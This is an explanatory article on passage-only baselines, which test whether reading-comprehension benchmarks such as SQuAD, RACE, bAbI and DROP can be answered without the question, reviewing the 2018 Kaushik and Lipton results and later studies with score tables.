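# Passage-Only Baselines as a Test for Annotation Artifacts in Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks

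## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and the idea of the passage-only test

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of test items for language models, each with a passage, a question about the passage and a correct answer. The model receives the passage and the question, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Researchers use the score to judge how well a machine can find or work out information in a text. They assume that a model has to combine the question with the passage in order to answer, an assumption that Kaushik and Lipton (2018) qualify with "presumably" in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* A passage-only baseline tests this assumption with a model that must answer from the passage without the true question. If it scores well, a model can answer at least some of the items correctly without matching the question to the passage.

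### Items and answer formats

Benchmarks differ in what they accept as an answer. Three formats are common, and a short invented passage is enough to show all of them:

> The lighthouse at Harlow Point opened in 1871. Its first keeper, Edith Marsh, lit the lamp every evening for thirty years. In 1901 a storm broke the lamp, and Marsh moved to the village, where she taught at the school. Her nephew, Tom Reed, repaired the lamp the following spring with a sailor named Jonas Pike.

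| Format | Question | Permitted answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The first person to keep the lighthouse was ____. | Edith Marsh; Tom Reed; Jonas Pike | Edith Marsh |
| Span | For how long did Marsh light the lamp? | Any run of words in the passage | thirty years |
| Multiple choice | What did Marsh do after she left the lighthouse? | (A) taught at a school; (B) sailed to Norway; (C) opened a bakery; (D) wrote a book | A |

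In the cloze format, the question is a sentence with a gap, and a program can produce many such questions from existing text. The Children's Book Test, for instance, takes twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book as the passage, deletes a word from the twenty-first, and offers ten candidates for the gap. In the span format, used in SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), the model marks a stretch of the passage as its answer. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a list of options, and the wrong options are called distractors. RACE, a large set of questions from school examinations, uses this format. Some benchmarks mix formats. DROP, for example, requires counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph, so the answer may be a number that isn't in the text.

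### How crowd workers write items

Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, write the items for many benchmarks. For the best-known of these, *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs, discarding any shorter than 500 characters. They showed workers one paragraph at a time and asked them to spend about four minutes on it and write up to five questions. After writing each question, the worker highlighted the shortest part of the paragraph that answered it. The workers were paid $9 an hour and produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

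A worker in a hurry might copy a sentence and turn it into a question, which a model could then answer by matching words. To discourage this, the builders asked workers to write hard questions in their own words, showed a reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copy and paste. For the development and test sets, other workers then read the questions with the paragraph and marked their own answers, adding at least two per question.

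None of this controls what a worker chooses to ask about. The worker reads the paragraph, picks something in it that would make a good answer, and writes a question to fit. With four minutes to write five questions, the worker has little time to search, and names and figures are easy to spot. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the answers in the development set by type, 19.8% were dates and other numbers and 32.6% were proper names. Those shares may just reflect what Wikipedia paragraphs contain. But if workers favour certain kinds of phrase, or certain places in the paragraph, a model could learn the preference and use it to guess what the question will be about.

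### Exact match, F1 and chance

For span and free answers, SQuAD's builders defined two scores that later benchmarks took over. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, after the scoring program has removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *P* be the fraction of the model's words that occur in the reference and *R* the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Then

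F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a model answers the lighthouse span question with "for thirty years". Two of its three words are in the reference answer "thirty years", so *P* = 2/3, and both reference words are in the model's answer, so *R* = 1. F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. If an item has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

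Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring the second worker's answer to each test question, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the disagreements between workers were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

The chance level is the score expected from guessing at random among the permitted answers. It is 25% for the multiple-choice item above and 33% for the cloze item with its three names. For spans it is close to zero. The lighthouse passage has 56 words and therefore 1,596 possible runs of words, only one of which is the answer, "thirty years". On the SQuAD test set, random guessing scored 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1, even with the guesses limited to grammatical phrases, which made the task easier. A passage-only score of 30% would therefore be far above chance on SQuAD but only slightly above it on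 a test with four options.

### Artifacts in the data, shortcuts in the model

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that results from how its items were written and predicts the answer, but is not part of the skill being tested. The term comes from work on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never" to contradict a premise. To write an entailed hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".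 The guidelines may have encouraged this, since their sample premise had two dogs running through a field and their sample entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors."

No single item of this sort is wrong, so a person checking them one at a time will find nothing to object to. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that artifacts become visible only across the whole dataset, which is where learning algorithms extract patterns.

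A shortcut is a rule that a model uses to get right answers on the benchmark without the intended skill. The literature often uses "shortcut" and "artifact" interchangeably, and Gururangan and colleagues write of "shortcuts in the data", but the two call for different evidence. Suppose the first name in the passage is the answer to 60% of a thousand cloze items like the one about the lighthouse, because the writers tended to ask about whoever came first. That is an artifact, and anyone can establish it by counting. Counting does not show whether a particular model answers with the first name regardless of the question, because that depends on the model. A model can also use a shortcut where there is no annotation artifact. In *VQA*, a benchmark of questions about photographs, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) mention the question of what colour a banana is. A model that says "yellow" without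 using the photograph relies on a fact about bananas, which is the same no matter who wrote the item.

Gururangan and colleagues gathered evidence that SNLI hypotheses contain cues to the answer and that full models use them. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label, which shows that the cues exist. They then split the test set into the items this classifier got right and those it got wrong, and ran three strong models that saw both sentences. The best of them scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The drop suggests that full models used the same cues, but this evidence is less conclusive because the second group may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues.

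### The logic of withholding the question

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, meaning a model from which the researcher withholds part of the input. A full-input model receives everything. In reading comprehension, researchers can withhold the passage, the question or the answer options. A question-only baseline receives the question and any options, but no passage. It succeeds when general knowledge or the wording of the question is enough. An options-only baseline receives only the answer options, so it can do better than chance only if right and wrong options differ in themselves, for example in length or style. A passage-only baseline receives the passage but not the question. In multiple-choice sets it also receives the options, so its input is more accurately called "passage and options".

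The reasoning behind the passage-only test goes as follows.

1. A passage supports many answers. The one about the lighthouse contains two years, a duration and a season, and each is the right answer to some question about time.
2. The question has the job of selecting one of them. A model that works by matching question to passage loses what it needs when the question is gone, and should fall to about the chance level.
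3. Suppose a model still answers well above chance. Then something in the passage, or in the passage and options together, predicts the answer.
4. A full-input model has access to the same thing. Its right answers on those items are therefore no evidence that it matched question and passage, although it may have done so.

The three lighthouse items give different results under this test. Without the span question, a reader cannot tell from the passage that "thirty years" is the answer. In the multiple-choice item, anyone who reads the passage and the four options will choose A, because the other options mention Norway, a bakery and a book, none of which appear in the passage. The reader would need the question if one distractor were "lit the lamp every evening", which is true of Marsh but does not answer the question. The cloze item falls between these two, since a guesser who always picks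 the first name happens to get it right.

The conclusion in step 4 concerns the benchmark's value as evidence, not whether any given model relies on annotation artifacts. A low baseline score also does not show that a benchmark is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues show that it rules out only patterns in the part of the input given to the baseline.

### Where the test came from

The idea reached reading comprehension from neighbouring fields. Question-only models appeared with the first benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. In 2015 Agrawal and colleagues reported scores of 50.39% for a model that never saw the image and 57.75% for one that did. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported a similar result on an older, smaller dataset, with 17.15% without the image and 19.43% with it. People who guessed without the image were right only 7.86%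 of the time, so the model had picked up more than common sense. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, treated such scores as a fault in the benchmark and noted that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, was right 87% of the time. In 2017, researchers working on the Story Cloze task, where a model picks the right ending for a four-sentence story, got the best results yet from a classifier that ignored the story and judged the writing style of the two endings. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, cite that work as their inspiration. They ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, beat the most-common-label baseline on six, and urged builders to report such a model with every new dataset. Later in 2018 Kaushik and Lipton applied the method to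 reading comprehension. They withheld the question and the passage in turn on five benchmarks, and found strong passage-only scores on some and weak ones on others.

### Where the classic benchmarks stand now

SQuAD, RACE and DROP date from 2016 to 2019, and the models that researchers first tested on them are long obsolete. The strongest system in the original SQuAD paper was a logistic regression with an F1 of 51.0%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks, including RACE, DROP and the second version of SQuAD, which adds unanswerable questions. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, and they found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old, as these three are, and 42.9% among those under two years old,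 but the difference was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues caution that saturation does not necessarily mean mastery. Top models may score similarly because they can do the task, or because the benchmark no longer measures what they cannot do.

The old tests are still used, mostly for models well below the frontier. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, lists SQuAD and DROP among its tests for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It scores both by F1 and also uses multiple-choice versions, which change the chance level and let models exploit any clues in the new wrong options. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses DROP as its reading-comprehension test. *Think Twice* (October 2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, includes DROP among 50 benchmarks. Small open models score from about 30 to about 72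 on it, so it still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones at that size. *UltraBERT* (2026) reports SQuAD 2.0 results for encoders, compact models that represent text but do not generate it.

Newer benchmarks test other kinds of reading. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) name SQuAD and DROP as typical tests of facts found in one place in a text, and propose asking instead what proportion of many viewer comments on a film or song are favourable. They found that models with only factual information about the film or song often came close to the right proportions. This is a partial-input result on a benchmark built in 2025. Researchers still use hypothesis-only models, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), and Akhtar and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models picked the right option on some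 multiple-choice benchmarks without reading the question.

A full-input score from 2018 is therefore a record of what the models of that year could do. A passage-only score from 2018 is still evidence about the original datasets, because their items and any artifacts in them have not changed, but a stronger model might find cues that the models of 2018 missed.

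## The 2018 passage-only results on five benchmarks

By 2018 hundreds of papers had reported progress in reading comprehension, but for many benchmarks nobody had published how well a model does with only the passage or only the question. Kaushik and Lipton ran both baselines on five of them: bAbI, the Children's Book Test, CNN, Who-did-What and SQuAD. Passage-only scores ranged from 100% on one bAbI task to 10.9% exact match on SQuAD, the only one of the five with questions written by crowd workers.

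### Where the items came from

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty tasks that each test one skill, such as counting or working out whom a pronoun refers to. A program simulates a small world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects, and describes events in short sentences such as "John picked up the apple." Templates produce the questions, and the simulation supplies the answers. The vocabulary is about 150 words.

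A program also made the Children's Book Test from 108 freely available books. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) divides the items by the kind of word missing from the last sentence: a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. The program picks the nine wrong options at random from the text, normally from words of the same kind.

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced the CNN benchmark, which uses the bullet points that the news site prints with its articles. A program deletes one name from a bullet point, and the model has to find it among the 26 or so named people, places and other entities in the article. The program also replaces every name with a marker such as "ent212" and reshuffles the markers each time it loads an item. Otherwise a model could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with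 "cancer" without using the article.

*Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) pairs news articles about the same events. The question is the first sentence of one article with a person's name removed, and the passage is the other article. The options are two to five people from the passage, and random guessing scores 32%. Onishi and colleagues kept the real names, but they removed questions to make simple rules less accurate. Choosing the first person in the passage was right 60% of the time, and choosing the person mentioned most often was right 61% of the time. They discarded 49.9% of the questions, selected so that the accuracy of these two rules and two others fell to 32% or 33%.

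People wrote the children's books, news stories and bullet points for ordinary readers. SQuAD is the only one of the five benchmarks with questions that people wrote specifically for it.

### How the question and the passage were removed

Kaushik and Lipton withheld the real question by pairing each passage and its correct answer with a random question. The lighthouse passage, for example, might keep the answer "thirty years" but come with a question about oxygen. The model still receives text where the question belongs, so its design can stay the same. Other researchers blank out the question instead. The paper compares these models with "those trained on the full dataset", which implies that the passage-only models had random questions in both training and testing.

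Removing the passage took more work because some benchmarks require a model to pick its answer out of the passage, and a random passage may not contain that answer. For those benchmarks, Kaushik and Lipton generated gibberish and put the candidate answers at random places in it. For SQuAD, they scattered the answers to all the relevant questions among random words.

They used three kinds of model, all recent at the time:

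- **Key-value memory network**, for bAbI and the Children's Book Test. It stores pieces of the passage as separate entries and consults them in three rounds. On bAbI it ignores the order of words within an entry.
- **Gated attention reader**, for CNN, Who-did-What, and the names and nouns of the Children's Book Test. It goes over the passage several times and ends with a probability for each candidate.
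- **QANet**, for SQuAD. It marks a span, and a combination of several QANets was at the top of the SQuAD leaderboard when the paper came out.

### Results on bAbI

All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Full input | Question-only | Passage-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4. Two-way relations | 100 | 22 | 59 |
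| 5. Three-way relations | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| 6. Yes or no | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7. Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 8. Lists | 97 | 34 | 79 |
| 9. Negation | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10. Uncertain facts | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11. Pronouns | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12. Joint subjects | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13. Plural pronouns | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 14. Time | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15. Deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16. Induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
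| 17. Position | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 18. Size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 19. Finding a path | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20. Motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

The passage-only model scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. (The abstract has "greater than 50%", but task 14 is at exactly 50% in the rounded table.) That count makes bAbI look a little worse than it is, because tasks 9 and 18 take yes-or-no answers, which guessing gets right about half the time. On task 9, the question-only and passage-only models score within a point of each other, possibly just because both mostly gave the more common answer.

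The results are more informative on tasks 1, 2, 11, 12 and 13, which ask where someone or something is. On these, the question-only model scored between 15% and 18%, about what it would get by picking one of six places at random, while the passage-only model scored between 53% and 94%.

Kaushik and Lipton say only that some of the tasks are easier than one might think, but the sample items that Weston and colleagues print suggest why. Each task has one or two kinds of question, so a model trained on it learns the form of the question and lacks only the person or object the question is about. Often the passage contains just one candidate. In the sample for task 7, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, and then gets some milk and an apple. The question is how many objects he is holding, and he is the only person in the story. In the sample for task 2, John picks up a football and Bob goes to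 the kitchen. The questions in this task are about where an object is, and the football is the only object in the story.

In the sample for task 13, Daniel and Sandra go to the office and then the garden, after which Sandra and John go to the kitchen and then the hallway. The question is where Daniel is. Guessing "hallway", the last place in the story, would be wrong for Daniel but right for Sandra or John. The passage-only score of 94% suggests that most items in this task are easier to guess than the sample. In task 20, a hungry character goes to the kitchen, and the question is either where he goes or why he went. To score 100%, a model has to work out which question was asked from the passage alone, probably from how far the story has progressed.

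Weston and colleagues had published similar scores three years earlier, but they had no passage-only scores to compare them with. Their LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, received both the passage and the question. It scored 72%, 74% and 94% on tasks 11, 12 and 13, while the passage-only scores are 71%, 74% and 94%. The match may be a coincidence, since the models differ, but it could also mean that the LSTM made almost no use of the question.

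### Task 3 and what a gap measures

The gap is the full-input score minus the passage-only score on the same items. On task 3 it is negative, because the memory network scored 39% with the true question and 60% without it. To answer the task's questions, such as "Where was the apple before the kitchen?", a model has to combine three facts. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) reports that the task's stories average 51.9 sentences, compared with 6 for task 1.

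Having the true question cannot make a task harder, because a model could ignore it and do whatever the passage-only model does. A full-input score of at least 60% must therefore be possible, and the 39% shows that this network, trained in this way, did badly on task 3. In earlier tests by Weston and colleagues, scores on the task ranged from 7%, for a classifier based on short word sequences, to 100%, for memory networks that could look up more than two facts and whose training data marked the relevant sentences. The gap is 40 points with a full-input score of 100% and minus 21 with a score of 39%, even though the dataset and the passage-only model are the same, so the gap depends on both models as well as the dataset.

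Kaushik and Lipton list tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20 as those where the passage-only model matches the full one. On tasks 13 and 20, the full model scores 94% and 100%, which suggests that most or all of the items can be answered without the question. On task 16, the passage-only model scores 47% and the full model 48%, but several of Weston and colleagues' models reached 100%, so the gap is small mostly because the full model does poorly.

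### Results on the other four benchmarks

The table gives percentages, except for the F1 row. For the Children's Book Test and Who-did-What, the passage-only models also saw the answer options. The gaps below are calculated from the scores because the paper's column of differences uses whichever partial-input baseline did better, and two of its entries do not match the scores beside them.

| Benchmark | Model | Full input | Question-only | Passage-only | Gap |
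|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated attention | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 34.1 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Memory network | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 | 13.2 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Gated attention | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 34.0 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 16.5 |
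| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| CNN | Gated attention | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Who-did-What | Gated attention | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 14.8 |
| Who-did-What, larger training set | Gated attention | 69.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 18.5 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 59.8 |
| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

**Who-did-What** has the smallest gap among the benchmarks in the table on which the full model did well. The gated attention reader answered 52.2% of questions correctly from the passage and options alone. It scored higher than all four rules that Onishi and colleagues had suppressed, and higher than five other simple systems of theirs that did use the question and scored between 46% and 52%.

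Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorised facts about particular people, which is possible because the names are real. None of the suppressed rules can explain the result alone, since each had fallen to about chance. One of them was to pick the surname that occurs most often in the news, so fame alone cannot explain it either. But a combination of several rules might still work. The test questions also come from later articles than the training questions, and Onishi and colleagues expected very little overlap in subject, which would limit the use of memorised facts. Running the baseline again with anonymised names would have tested the explanation directly. Onishi and colleagues had already anonymised the data for two of their own models, but Kaushik and Lipton did not try the passage-only baseline on such a version.

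The entities in **CNN** are anonymised, and Kaushik and Lipton think this may be why scores there fall so far when either input is missing. Without the question, the model scored 38.3%. Hermann and colleagues had got 33.2% by always choosing the entity mentioned most often in the article, so the trained model scored only about five points higher than a rule that needs no training. Hermann and colleagues had written that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Anonymising stops a model from using world knowledge, but it leaves cues like frequency in place.

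Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze sets they tested, despite known problems. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, had checked 100 items by hand. Errors by the program that tracks names had spoiled 8 of them, and another 17 were ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. Only 2 required more than one sentence of the article. A passage-only baseline would not reveal any of this, because an item can require the question even if it is flawed or takes very little reading to answer.

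On the **Children's Book Test**, the gap again depended heavily on the model. For the same missing names, it was 10.9 points with the memory network and 34.1 with the gated attention reader. The passage also mattered less than the question. For verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the passage. For names, the question-only reader scored 50.6%, higher than 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had published. People who saw only the question got 52.0% of the names right.

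Kaushik and Lipton also tested a memory network on this benchmark with only the last of the passage's 20 sentences, and compared it with the same network given all 20. Accuracy on names was 22.8% with the last sentence and 22.6% with all 20. The corresponding figures were 24.8% and 31.6% for nouns, 45.0% and 48.8% for verbs, and 37.9% and 34.1% for prepositions. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they conclude that "only the last is needed for accurate prediction". This result deserves more caution, because the network stores whole sentences, a method that Hill and colleagues had already found poorly suited to the test, and its 22.6% on names is far below the gated attention reader's 74.9%. People's accuracy on names rose from 52.0% to 81.6% when they had the full passage. The experiment shows that a weak model made little use of the other 19 sentences, but it doesn't establish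 whether those sentences are useful.

### SQuAD and the crowd workers

On **SQuAD**, QANet's exact match fell from 70.7% to 10.9% without the question, and its F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8. Without the passage it scored almost nothing, which Kaushik and Lipton attributed to the format, since a model that must mark a span has to consider the passage. They said SQuAD was designed with unusual care, but a correct guess is far less likely with spans than with a few answer options, and a low passage-only score can leave other artifacts undetected.

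Programs built the four benchmarks with the higher passage-only scores, and no crowd worker wrote any of their questions, so crowd workers' habits cannot explain those scores. The regularities must come from the templates and small world of bAbI, the way a program chooses what to delete and which options to offer, or the source texts, since a news story tends to keep mentioning the person it is about. The hypothesis-only results on SNLI are still strong evidence that crowd workers' habits can produce artifacts. The 2018 results also don't prove that crowd workers write better items than programs do, because SQuAD, the crowd-written benchmark, differs from the other four in its answer format too.

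Kaushik and Lipton speculate that because a program can produce a cloze dataset, it may be published and used in many later studies without anyone having looked closely at the items. Someone who writes questions by hand at least has to think about what it takes to answer them. This explanation is not entirely fair to the builders of the cloze sets. Hill and colleagues published question-only baselines and human scores without the passage, and Onishi and colleagues threw away half their questions to defeat simple rules. But neither group reported a passage-only run with a strong trained model.

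### Recommendations and their reception

Kaushik and Lipton first recommend that every paper introducing a reading-comprehension dataset report question-only and passage-only baselines, and that later papers claiming an improvement report them too. Many new models of the time supposedly worked by matching question and passage better. If a new model gains three points on the full task, and its passage-only version also gains three points, better matching is probably not the reason. Kaushik and Lipton also ask researchers to test how much of the passage a model needs and to be careful with cloze datasets.

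Kaushik and Lipton doubted that publishing incentives would favour any of this. A dataset paper may have a better chance of acceptance if it leaves out a baseline that makes the dataset look easy. Reviewers often want a new architecture, so a paper on a new model may do better with an unsupported explanation of why it works than with experiments that might undermine that explanation. They raised this as a concern and gave no data on acceptance.

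Some benchmark builders followed this advice within a year. *DROP* (2019) cites Kaushik and Lipton and reports both baselines, using a QANet in which zeros replace the representation of the question or the paragraph. The paragraph-only version scored 0.14% exact match and 2.26 F1, against 25.50% and 28.36 for the full QANet. The low paragraph-only score is less impressive than it looks, because these models can only answer with a span of text and about two thirds of DROP's answers are numbers, many of which the model would have to calculate.

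Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, trained two passage-only models on a crowd-written benchmark that tests tracking of who or what a text refers to. The better one reached 29.27 F1, while the same type of model scored 66.39 when also given the question. Both papers cite Kaushik and Lipton, alongside Gururangan and colleagues, as having found artifacts in crowdsourced datasets, and *DROP* gives SQuAD as an example. This description fits Gururangan and colleagues' work on SNLI, but Kaushik and Lipton had found their highest scores on program-generated datasets and had singled out SQuAD for praise.

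*Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (2019) also tests how much context a model needs. Each question in its benchmark asks the reader to apply a background passage to a described situation. To look for annotation artifacts, the researchers ran their models without the background passage. The larger model's F1 on the test set fell only from 61.1 to 60.4, so it was getting almost nothing from the passage.

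## How to withhold the question in training and testing

Kaushik and Lipton replaced the real questions with random ones, apparently in both training and testing. Some later researchers removed the question from only the training items or only the test items, and others skipped training and prompted an existing language model. These scores are all treated as results "without the question", although they measure different things.

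### The standard procedure

Feng and colleagues describe a four-step procedure for partial-input baselines. The version below is for a passage-only baseline and adds a fifth step for repetition.

1. Decide what the model will receive: the passage or, in a multiple-choice benchmark, the passage and options.
2. Remove the question from every training item and every test item, and leave the correct answers as they are.
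3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

Many of the models in this section are versions of BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task. Training such a model "from scratch" means starting from the pretrained version, because a copy already trained on complete items may have learned something from their questions. The full-input model should be of the same type and have the same training settings. Otherwise, the gap between the two models' scores partly reflects other differences between them.

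A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the training items. Seeds matter most on small benchmarks. MC160, the smaller part of the short-story benchmark MCTest, has only 280 training items and 240 test items. A score of 60% on MC160 also has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 240), or about 3 points, which repeated training does not reduce. On the roughly 4,900 test items of RACE, the same score has a standard error of 0.7 points.

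### Four results on RACE

RACE has four options per question, so the chance level is 25%. Four papers have withheld its questions, in three different ways. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) removed them from both training and testing. *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (Shah, Gupta and Roth, 2020) trained a model on complete items and blanked out the question only in testing. *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2020) did the same with a smaller model. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained without questions and tested on items that still had them.

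| Study | Model | Question in training | Question in testing | Full-input score | Score with question withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | No | No | 82.9 | 60.8 |
| Shah and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Yes | No | 84.8 | 62.8 |
| Si and colleagues, middle school | BERT-large | No | Yes | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Si and colleagues, high school | BERT-large | No | Yes | 64.7 | 57.8 |
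| Yu and colleagues | BERT-base | Yes | No | 64.7 | 51.0 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. BERT-base is much smaller than the other models, and Shah and colleagues scored the development set. Si and colleagues report the middle-school and high-school exams separately. Their scores, weighted by the number of items, average 67.9% with complete training items and 57.8% without questions, a difference of about 10 points. The differences in the other three studies are 22, 22 and 14 points.

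The result from Berzak and colleagues is the most informative about RACE itself. Their model could learn from the whole training set what in the passage and options predicts the answer, and the test items had the same format as the training items. It got 60.8% right, so a model can answer at least that share of the items without the question.

Shah and colleagues and Yu and colleagues took models that normally receive a question and tested them without one. As in the standard procedure, a high score shows that the items can be answered without the question. A low score is harder to interpret, because the items may still contain cues that the model never learned to use or cannot use when the question is missing. For example, Shah and colleagues retrained their model with extra items, some of which had a blank question, and labelled every option in those items as wrong. With the question, the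 retrained model scored 83.9%, almost as well as before. Without the question, retraining lowered the score on the same items from 62.8% to 12.4%, half the chance level. The score without the question therefore depends on the model as much as on the dataset.

Si and colleagues tested a third condition, in which a model is fine-tuned without questions and then tested on ordinary items. This is less like a passage-only baseline than it sounds, because the model still sees the questions during testing.

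### Training without questions on seven test sets

Si and colleagues ran their experiment on five benchmarks, two of which have two parts. Crowd workers wrote MCTest, which consists of children's stories, and MCScript and MCScript2.0, which are about everyday activities and partly require common sense. RACE and DREAM come from English examinations in China, and the passages in DREAM are dialogues. The table gives BERT-large's accuracy after four kinds of training, always on test items with passage, question and options. (For MCScript2.0 they used the development set, because its test set was not yet public.)

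| Test set | Chance | Complete training items | No questions in training | Scrambled questions in training | Only options in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, MC160 | 25.0 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 70.8 | 31.8 |
| MCTest, MC500 | 25.0 | 69.3 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 38.3 |
| RACE, middle school | 25.0 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 41.9 |
| RACE, high school | 25.0 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 62.5 | 45.3 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 72.5 |
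| MCScript2.0 | 50.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 68.1 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 41.5 |

Training without questions lowered scores by 17.9 points on the middle-school part of RACE and by 0.6 points on DREAM, with the other five sets in between. Without the questions, the model kept 65% of its lead over chance on middle-school RACE and 98% on DREAM, both from examinations, and between 74% and 92% on the four crowd-written sets. These results are not evidence that crowd workers write more guessable items than examiners do.

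On DREAM, the difference of 0.6 points is about 12 items out of 2,041, which could easily be chance, so the questions in the training set appear not to have helped BERT-large. When Yu and colleagues removed the question from DREAM at test time, BERT-base fell from 61.5% to 57.1%. It also lost less than five points when they removed the question from both training and testing. Both BERT models therefore kept most of their accuracy on DREAM without the questions. But even with complete items they got more than a third of the test wrong, and the items they missed may be the ones that require the question. A stronger model could have a much larger gap between its scores with and without the question.

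Si and colleagues conclude that BERT does well "without even reading the question or the passage". This conflicts with their description of the experiment, which left the test set unmodified, so the model received the question at test time and may have used it. For each option, they joined the passage, the question and that option into a single text for BERT to score. Suppose a model fine-tuned on items without questions learns to prefer options that agree with the passage. In the test, the text it has to compare with the passage changes from "taught at a school" to "What did Marsh do after she left the lighthouse? taught at a school". BERT learned in pretraining to interpret words from the words around them, so the question can affect the score even though fine-tuning included no questions.

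The question might help the model find the relevant sentence, or the unfamiliar extra words might make the model less accurate. The score of 57.7% could thus be higher or lower than the same model would get from the passage and options alone. Scoring the trained model again on test items without the questions would have shown whether the questions raised or lowered its score.

Si and colleagues trained models on questions whose words they had shuffled at random. On six of the seven sets, this worked better than training with no questions, and scores were usually within three or four points of normal training. These results are consistent with a model that relies on keywords more than on grammar. On the seventh set, DREAM, scrambled questions led to a score 11.7 points lower than no questions. This is odd, since the model could have learned to ignore the scrambled questions, and Si and colleagues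 do not explain it. One bad training run could produce a result like this, and repeating the run with other seeds would show whether it did.

### What to put in place of the question

With BERT and similar models, a researcher can leave the question out, which shortens the input. Older networks such as QANet take the question as a separate input and compare it with the passage word by word, so they need something in its place, such as a random question or the zeros that *DROP* used. A random question keeps the input's usual length and vocabulary. Shah and colleagues replaced the question with a blank, using the special marker that RoBERTa normally receives at the beginning of a text.

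What replaces the question probably matters little if the model is trained and tested with the same replacement, because it learns to ignore that part of the input. If researchers replace the question only at test time, a model trained with questions may fail just because the input is unfamiliar, and they would wrongly conclude that the benchmark has no cues.

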